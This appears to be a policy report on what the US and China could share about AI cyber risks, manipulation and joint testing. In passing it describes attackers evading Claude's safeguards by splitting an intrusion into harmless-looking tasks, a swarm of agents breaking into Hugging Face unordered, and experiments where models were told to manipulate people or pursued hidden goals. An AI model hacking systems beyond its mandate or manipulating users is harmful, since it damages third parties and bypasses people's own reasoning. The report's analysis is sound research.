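On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organizations use the model to secure their own software.

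Chow reports that senior officials in both countries grew more worried about AI after that. A week before Trump went to Beijing, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called Mythos a reason to open official talks. It cited the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing could hurt the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did. Harm on that scale would make L large in Alder's calculation, even if the attack never reached Alder's own networks.

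Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly argued that the United States and China need not trust each other before cooperating on the proposed alert system, as long as they acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell both the models and the defences, so they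 gain from a sense of urgency. The intelligence agencies have less of a commercial interest, but they may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

### What tests of hacking skill have found

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. The evidence that AI has improved sharply is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws.

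The most detailed government results come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

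Ten attempts is a small sample, and with three successes, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. A bigger problem is that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who succeeds 30 per cent of the time and can retry freely has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but on a defended network the first failure might end the attack. The Institute concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

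Failures in such tests are also weak evidence, because they go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the version Glasswing participants received later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI, a research group that had no part in building the model, reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Combining many tests makes the result depend less on any one of them. But many of the scores came from the developers, and the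 index does not measure how a model would perform against a hospital whose staff are watching for attacks.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although a flaw is easier to recognize once someone has found it.

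To separate the model's skill from the effect of spending, researchers would have to give an older model the same code and budget. No one has done this yet. For now, Epoch AI thinks the practical gain is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious, which still saves defenders a good deal of work.

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model. Its successor, Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7 per cent of runs in one benchmark of whole attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Each company sets its own thresholds, so they are a poor way to compare models.

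### Real misuse, and one large accident

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations around the world and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. Some of the passwords that Claude listed as stolen did not work. The attackers had posed as security professionals and split the operation into harmless-looking tasks, much as the red-teamer did with Heron.

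Such cases have changed how experts write about the risk. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition covers real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

Company reports show that real attackers chose to use a model and got something out of it, which evaluations cannot show. They are much less useful for judging how common this is. A company sees only its own users, catches only some of the abusers and decides which cases to publish. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware will never appear in such a report, so a fall in reported cases could simply mean that attackers had moved to other models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence for blaming a particular state.

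The best-known AI break-in of 2026 happened without anyone ordering it. Lim and Kok report that in July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The accident shows that models can get into a working company's systems, which the simulations could not establish. One case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

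### What a government could tell a rival

Each of the five common ways to reduce cyber risk from AI involves some information that would help a rival's defenders more than its attackers. The table separates this information from what a government would probably withhold.

| Practice | Could share | Would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | How to choose and vet participants; when wider release begins | Flaws they have found but not repaired |
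| Refusals and monitoring | Types of request to block; how to treat security professionals | Exact triggers; users' logs |
| Protection of model weights | General security requirements | Its own defences and their gaps |
| Faster patching | Advice, deadlines and finished repairs | Which vital systems remain unrepaired |
| Coordinated disclosure | Contacts, time limits and report formats | Details of unrepaired flaws |

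Early access gives defenders a head start. Glasswing limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, and OpenAI at first reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Chinese users benefit indirectly when an American company fixes software they also use. Makers of Chinese software get no such help, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the programme as giving American companies a weapon first. The US government would probably not offer China access to the model, but it could say when the restricted period will end so that Chinese hospitals and banks can prepare too, although even a date would reveal something about American plans.

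Some details of refusals and monitoring are risky to share. Each side could explain how it tells a paid security tester from an attacker, or how often its filters block honest users, but the exact rules would show attackers what to avoid. American companies also use the same monitoring to catch distillation. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's awareness. China called this groundless. An American engineer who explained to a Chinese counterpart how a company spots suspicious accounts might make that company's models easier to copy.

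Warnings about particular attackers have a similar problem. If Anthropic was right that Beijing sponsored the 2025 group, anyone who warned Beijing would have told it that its hackers had been caught. A government could safely pass on such a warning only if it was fairly sure that the attackers were ordinary criminals.

The two countries could agree on security requirements for model weights, such as limiting how many employees can copy them, without describing their own defences.

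Patching is the easiest practice to share. The AI Security Institute publicly recommends prompt security updates, strict control of accounts, careful configuration and thorough logging. This advice matters more now because defenders will have to patch flaws much faster if models like Mythos become widely available. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so companies protect customers better by releasing it everywhere at once than country by country.

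### Reporting flaws to governments that use them

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the flaw. Companies and researchers have long done this across borders. It becomes difficult when one of the parties informed is a government that also conducts hacking.

China's rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The ministry passes the reports to other agencies, including the national computer emergency centre. A researcher in China may tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its product, but may not give unpublished details to other foreigners. The rule helps officials warn Chinese users quickly and gives the state early knowledge of unrepaired flaws.

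The United States has no general rule of this kind, but its agencies keep some of the flaws they find. Officials weigh secrecy against public safety in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers this process tilted toward secrecy. Citing two anonymous sources, Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a flaw in popular encryption software, for at least two years and had exploited it. The agency denied this.

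Suppose an American company's model finds a flaw in a Chinese router. If the company tells the maker, the Chinese government will know within two days, perhaps weeks before customers have a fix. If it tells only the US government, the NSA may have to decide whether to give up a flaw it could exploit. Neither government could prove to the other that it had not used the flaw before it was fixed.

People who favour dialogue share this double interest. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, one of the former officials who value the talks for what they reveal about China, also spoke of learning how to exploit Chinese vulnerabilities. A Chinese delegate who read that would have good reason to say little in the talks.

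A government that is unwilling to give up hacking can still want to prevent criminal hacking. It can also agree on contacts and time limits, or on a rule that neither side delays a fix once the vendor has one. This rule would not cover the flaws that each country keeps secret, which makes it easier to accept but also limits what it can achieve.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

A dispute over AI and encryption has tested how much a country will disclose about a weakness that affects everyone. Much of the internet relies on two families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. According to Segal's *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, the usual assumption was that such computers might be five to ten years away. Governments and companies had therefore begun moving slowly to post-quantum cryptography,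 which uses different mathematics.

During 2026, AI companies found weaknesses faster than expected and published some of them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. On 30 November, Anthropic released results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown these results to outside cryptographers and the US government. None of these findings threatened systems in use, so publishing them did little harm, and it let other experts check the work.

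The companies treated another set of findings differently, restricting access to them. On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, announced that American companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography currently in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster upgrade, and they did not identify the affected systems. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop similar attacks.

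The government had also asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that one of intelligence officials' fears was that China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company complied with the request. *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued testing. In their own statement, they do not announce a pause, and they defend the research as a way to give defenders time.

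The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Some evidence for this comes from China, which in September published 119 proposals for new encryption standards and invited researchers worldwide to test them. A team from universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in two months. The team credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.AI's model contributed to 56 of the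 63. These flaws were in experimental designs and were probably easier to find than flaws in systems that experts have attacked for decades. The findings show that Chinese models can help find such flaws, but not that they could soon repeat the American discoveries.

The China competition also shows what rivals can share. Nobody yet depended on the draft standards, so publishing a flaw helped the designers and endangered no one. When encryption is already in use, published details of a flaw help attackers until users have upgraded.

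In the American case, the remedy reached other countries without the attack method. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued a similar warning, and China's state broadcaster CGTN reported the American one in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). A bank in Shanghai can act on the advice without knowing how the attack works. It also has some reason to believe the advice, because the NSA gave it to the owners of America's classified systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own upgrades by several years, to the first half of 2027.

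But the warning came late, and users abroad may have lost months, since VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, and foreign governments may suspect that the United States does the same. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies did, which nobody can answer without access to classified information.

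Even the careful wording left clues about the secret attack. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the algorithms that the NSA had told its users to remove and inferred that the attack might work on common elliptic curves without a quantum computer. That inference may be wrong, but a Chinese intelligence service can make the same comparison. IAPS warned delegates that precautions can reveal capabilities in this way.

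The planned US-China incident channel might not have helped. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's own models. A model that finds a weakness during a laboratory test has harmed nobody, so the US government could have kept silent under that description. If the two governments want the channel to cover such discoveries, they will have to include them in their definition of an incident and agree on how much a warning must contain. It may be enough to specify which systems to upgrade and by when.

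### How far non-state misuse is common ground

Many proposals for the talks assume that neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have powerful hacking tools. Bessent's "protocol" on non-state actors is based on this assumption, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite a Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from such groups. They also endorse a suggestion by Kyle Chan of Brookings that the two governments share limited information about misuse.

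The United States and China have a common interest in stopping cybercriminals, but they may disagree about who counts as one. A criminal group may sell stolen data to an intelligence service or work for one part-time. Either government could ask for help against hackers whom the other finds useful. In their 2 December statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA anticipate the use of AI "by cybercriminals and our adversaries", treating the two as parts of one problem. U.S. and Chinese interests probably overlap most on groups that attack targets in both countries for money.

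Open-weight models limit what the two governments could achieve even against those groups. The AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That lag alone would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in building exploits. If open-weight models follow the trend at the usual lag, they will match it 11 to 15 months after its release, between March and July 2027. Epoch AI's interval for the seven-month lead is 3 to 13 months, which widens the range to between November 2026 and January 2028.

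These dates are rough estimates based on the assumptions that the trend stays straight and that the lag for hacking equals the lag on general benchmarks. They still suggest that restricted access gives defenders months, or perhaps a year or two, of extra time.

An agreement to keep powerful models from non-state actors would therefore soon depend on limits on open weights, which neither government is ready to impose. Patching, early warning and advance notice of a release do not require these limits. A Chinese developer that plans to publish a model's weights could first give hospitals, banks and software makers access to the model for a few months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. American officials could explain how to run such a programme without revealing any software vulnerabilities. American networks would be safer if the developer included the makers of software used in both countries.

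## Harmful manipulation: experiments and competing definitions

Tests for harmful manipulation lack the clear result of a hacking exercise, in which the model either retrieves the flag or fails. A model that changes someone's mind may have lied to them, played on their fears or given them a good argument, and governments do not agree on which of these they want to prevent.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and dependence

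Suppose a customer asks a savings chatbot whether to move $5,000 from a safe fund to a risky one. The chatbot sets out the fees and past returns of both funds and recommends the risky one. In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this rational persuasion, because the customer can examine the evidence and reject the advice.

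Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses the person's ability to reason. For example, a chatbot might manipulate a customer who has mentioned a fear of poverty by repeatedly bringing it up, even if everything the chatbot says is true. If the chatbot instead invents a 12 per cent return, that is deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation.

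Emotional dependence does not fit this scheme. The same customer might spend four hours every night with a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner, and stop seeing anyone else. The customer's opinions may not have changed, so an experiment that measures opinions before and after a conversation would miss the harm.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, because it does not respect their right to decide for themselves. Harm in the outcome occurs only if the attempt works and the person ends up worse off. A developer can look for manipulative attempts before releasing a model, but much of the harm in outcomes appears only afterwards.

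### What each text tries to prevent

European law concentrates on outcomes. A recital of the EU AI Act describes techniques that impair free choice in ways people do not notice or cannot resist. But according to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the Act bans such practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", targeting either whole populations or people whose decisions have serious consequences. This would exclude the savings customer but might include a finance minister. The listed means include persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting, so a model could meet the definition without lying, although the word "distortion" suggests that the drafters had something worse than honest argument in mind.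 The Code's glossary also applies "deception" to a model that fools its own testers, so one official discussing deception could mean deceiving voters while another means deceiving evaluators.

Google DeepMind defines the risk by what a model could do if misused. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, next to weapons and hacking. In March 2026, however, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory. The company also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. *Google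 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, identifies this self-assessment as a weakness of the whole framework.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory treats persuasion and manipulation as a single risk area. Liu and colleagues rated most models yellow because of the models' "effective influence on humans". By that standard, a model that persuades people honestly is considered as risky as one that tricks them.

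China's government has two sets of rules. The older set requires companies to file algorithms that could sway public opinion. It applies based on an algorithm's reach, whether or not the algorithm has misled anyone. The newer set covers companion chatbots. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the late December 2025 draft as a significant expansion beyond content control towards psychological harm. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities were worried about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

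Two test cases show how much these texts differ. In one, a chatbot uses accurate arguments to change the minds of a million voters. In the other, a lonely user cannot stop chatting with a chatbot. The answers in the table are interpretations, since no regulator has ruled on either case.

| Text | What it looks for | Accurate arguments, a million voters | Lonely user who cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
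| EU Code of Practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | Possibly | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Power to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Possibly | Probably not |
| Chinese rules on public opinion | Power to sway the public | Yes | No |
| Chinese companion measures | Dependency, psychological harm, exploitation | Only if the service is a companion and breaks content limits | Yes |
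| Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests | Effective influence on people | Yes | Probably not |

A joint declaration against "harmful manipulation" would therefore commit its signatories to very little until they said which of these cases they meant.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In its first safety framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, focuses on three areas of capability, which do not include persuasion. OpenAI made the change even though its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

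OpenAI's reason was that it already forbids people from using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support that ban. The blogger thezvi quotes and rejects this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, having considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

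The change also makes a contrast found in 2024 documents out of date. In those documents, American companies named persuasion as a dangerous capability, while Chinese texts rarely did.

### Experiments on political opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team ran three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants in total. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models, then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

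The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in a typical condition they moved opinion 9.4 points further than in the control group. A month later, the team recontacted some participants who had talked with GPT-4o, then a leading model, and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4. Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values did.

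When a newer version of GPT-4o received that instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive. When the team told another model to make things up, the model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The team estimated that the most persuasive setup, combining every helpful feature, would move people by 15.9 points on average and initial opponents by 26.5, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

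These results give OpenAI some support. If a model's size adds so little, persuasion is not mainly a frontier risk, and a framework for frontier capabilities may be the wrong place for it. But OpenAI's alternative, usage rules, cannot stop people from making another developer's model more persuasive, as the team did in the same study. They added a second model to a small open-weight model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of an earlier version of GPT-4o.

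Lin and colleagues reported election experiments in *Nature*, including one in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained after a month. Smithsonian Magazine reported a shift of about ten points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

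For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. David Rand, who worked on both papers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than the effect of campaign advertisements. Support for a candidate and vote choice are slightly different measures, because a voter whose support rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for the opponent.

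Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two American studies on controversial issues. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text. Their sample was much larger, so they could detect smaller differences, but the two teams also used different issues and kinds of conversation.

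### A comparison across three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering savings and health as well as politics. One group talked with a model instructed to use manipulative techniques. A second talked with a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to invent facts or deceive. A third read a set of flip cards. Because the cards were also one-sided, the study measures what a conversation adds to a slanted text, whereas the British experiments measured the whole effect of a conversation.

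Participants also had to act on their opinions. They could sign a petition, for instance, or give up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. In the savings task they could stake an extra $1 on the investment plan they had chosen. The campaign groups, funds and health supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

The model was most effective on savings. With or without instructions to manipulate, it did better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and at getting them to stake their bonus. On public policy, it shifted more opinions and gained more signatures than the cards, but not significantly more donations. The health results were mixed. The model reversed more preferences than the cards when instructed to manipulate, but without those instructions it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. One possible explanation is that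 participants found the health cards especially convincing because they took the form of reviews by other users.

An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as false promises and appeals to guilt. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons, so some may be due to chance. A government that counts only manipulative phrases could easily misjudge which model is more persuasive.

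The differences between countries matter most for international talks. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an existing opinion but more likely to take action or spend money.

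Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The comparisons pool the experimental groups and measure how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much more effective the AI was than the cards. Indian participants might donate more readily whatever they have just read. The topics also differed (the Indian ones included farm subsidies), as did the bonus, which was ₹180 in India and $3 in the United States.

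### From a paid conversation to a whole country

None of these experiments measured the effect of AI persuasion on an election or any other national decision. Researchers paid people to take part, and the participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Outside the laboratory, people can close the chat, ignore the chatbot or hear the opposite view soon afterwards.

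A campaign's effect on average opinion depends heavily on how many people it reaches. If 2 per cent of voters have a conversation that moves each of them by 10 points, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. If 40 per cent of that effect lasts a month, 0.08 points remain. If half of voters have such conversations, average opinion moves by 5 points, and 2 points remain after a month. The experiments provide good estimates of the initial 10-point effect and a rough estimate of the 40 per cent that lasts, but they do not measure reach. Hackenburg and colleagues consider reach a critical bottleneck, because few people may choose to have the long, fact-filled conversations that work best.

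The true effect could also be larger than the experiments measured. The longest follow-up was one month after a short conversation, while people may use the same assistant every day for years. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people learn to discount them. The models in the *Science* study are also old now.

Ethics rules also limit these experiments. Researchers may not cause serious harm to test whether a model can cause it, so Akbulut and colleagues had to use small bonuses and invented supplements. They also left out the conditions in which one would most expect dependence and fraud: voice and video, companionship and romance, and especially vulnerable people.

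### Tests on simulated people

Experiments with thousands of participants are slow and expensive, so many developers have other AI models play the user. Akbulut and colleagues cite OpenDeception, which tests for deception by having AI agents talk to one another. Such a test can show how often a model attempts to manipulate, but not whether those attempts would change a person's mind.

Even counts of manipulation attempts can be misleading. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative techniques appeared more often in simulated conversations about public policy than in those with real people, whether or not the model was instructed to manipulate. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. For instance, a simulated user may continue an argument that a person would have abandoned, which gives the model more opportunities to use these techniques.

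A simulated user could also be too easy to persuade if its developer trained it to be agreeable. Two governments that tested the same model with different simulated users might therefore get different results and wrongly conclude that one had found a danger the other missed. Simulations are still useful for finding cases worth testing on people and, provided the simulated user stays the same, for checking whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the last.

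### The dispute over political speech

Governments generally object to fraud and to foreign attempts to manipulate their citizens. But some also try to manipulate opinion themselves, at home or abroad. As with hacking, a government can want this capability for itself while fearing its use by others.

The United States and China also take opposite positions on political speech. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk framework, while most of China's binding AI rules stem from its effort to control politically sensitive content. An American delegate would therefore have trouble agreeing to a shared list of harmful messages, especially since a Chinese delegate would be reluctant to leave politics off it.

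This is why some people oppose any rule on AI manipulation. Whoever defines manipulation can apply the word to an opponent's arguments. The experiments strengthen this objection, because the most effective technique in the British study was supplying facts and evidence. A limit on persuasive power would therefore restrict a model that is good at explaining why a government is wrong. A rule against only inaccurate claims would look partisan to many Americans, because chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country Lin and colleagues studied.

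One reply is that a test can examine methods without judging opinions. A false promise or an invented deadline is manipulative whichever side uses it. Testers can also have the model argue both for and against the same policy, as Akbulut and colleagues did, and check that they apply the same standard to each. Testing a model also does not ban what it says. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists threats to freedom of expression and information among the risks that companies should consider.

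This reply justifies research, but probably not a shared political test. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight techniques, including disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings. An official could find both of these in an ordinary speech against corruption. Governments that disagree about which speeches are legitimate would still need a judge whom both sides accept, even if the procedure were neutral.

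### A narrower agenda

Fraud is easier to define than political manipulation because the victim has lost money to a lie and courts in both countries recognise the offence. Cooperation also has a precedent in the US-China agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency. The savings experiment shows that a chatbot can influence how people use their money, but participants chose between two invented funds, so it does not show how well a model would run a scam. Officials could exchange descriptions of new schemes and advice for banks. They would have to be more careful about sharing the exact signals that companies use to spot fraudsters, for the same reason as with hackers.

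Both sides have some legal basis for protecting children. The EU AI Act addresses the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age, and the Chinese companion measures respond to the exploitation of vulnerable users. But the *Science* study admitted only adults, and there is little other experimental evidence to exchange. Deciding what children may read is also political. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the Chinese draft on companions barred content involving obscenity and violence, a ban many governments would accept for minors, but also content involving illegal religious activities or endangering national security. Talks would avoid most of this political difficulty if they covered how to check a user's age rather than what content is suitable.

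Companion chatbots are the most practical topic for dialogue. Xinhua (2026) reports that China's rules apply to services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, education and work assistance. Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. Other countries could examine and try out each of these procedures. A Chinese regulator could explain how often the distress warnings are false, or whether people simply move to another app when they reach a time limit, without discussing elections or revealing anything about a frontier model. Other countries are working on the same problems, and Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls China only the latest to act.

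One difficulty is that a provider has to monitor very private conversations to look for distress, and privacy was the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between American and Chinese documents. Another is that the draft covered services for the public in mainland China and left out products aimed at users abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. If the final rules keep that exclusion, a Chinese company could offer foreigners a companion without the safeguards it owes its users at home. Other governments could reasonably ask Beijing to apply the same duties to exports, but they would then have to consider applying them to their own.

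Measurement methods are the remaining candidate, and work on them has begun in Europe. Companies that signed the EU Code have discussed how to build realistic tests for manipulation in chatbots, other companies' applications and AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Akbulut and colleagues have published their protocols, so a laboratory in Shanghai or Nairobi can repeat the study without asking permission.

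Some of the tools are less safe to share. To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and another to predict which reply would change a person's mind. Anyone who obtained either model could use it to run a persuasion campaign. Governments could share questionnaires, comparison groups and rules for protecting participants, but keep the trained models and the most persuasive conversations to themselves.

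Neither the *Science* and *Nature* experiments nor Google DeepMind's included participants in China. Government institutes have run joint tests in several languages, but translated tests measure only how a model answers and don't show how people in another country react to it. American and Chinese researchers could give the same savings task to people in both countries, with the same comparison group, to find out whether the AI's advantage over a printed card differs. Such a study would avoid political speech, but it would reveal little about elections, since Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain did not reliably predict results in others.

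## Joint testing and evaluation guidance among government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) ran the government tests in several languages. Since late 2024, its members have compared scores, code and test logs, and their record is the best available evidence of what happens when governments share an AI safety practice. They have found it surprisingly hard to run the same test in two countries, and have agreed on much of how to fix this, but not on what to do about a bad result.

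### How the Network began and changed

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Network's ten members, including the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya, chose four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and sharing information with a wider group of countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but these criteria do not define how much risk is acceptable.

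At the same time, the United States announced a taskforce of federal agencies, including the NSA and the Defense Department, to test models for weapons and hacking risks. From the start, then, American officials ran the most sensitive tests themselves and worked with allies mainly on testing methods.

China has never been a member of the network, and American policy makes an invitation unlikely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

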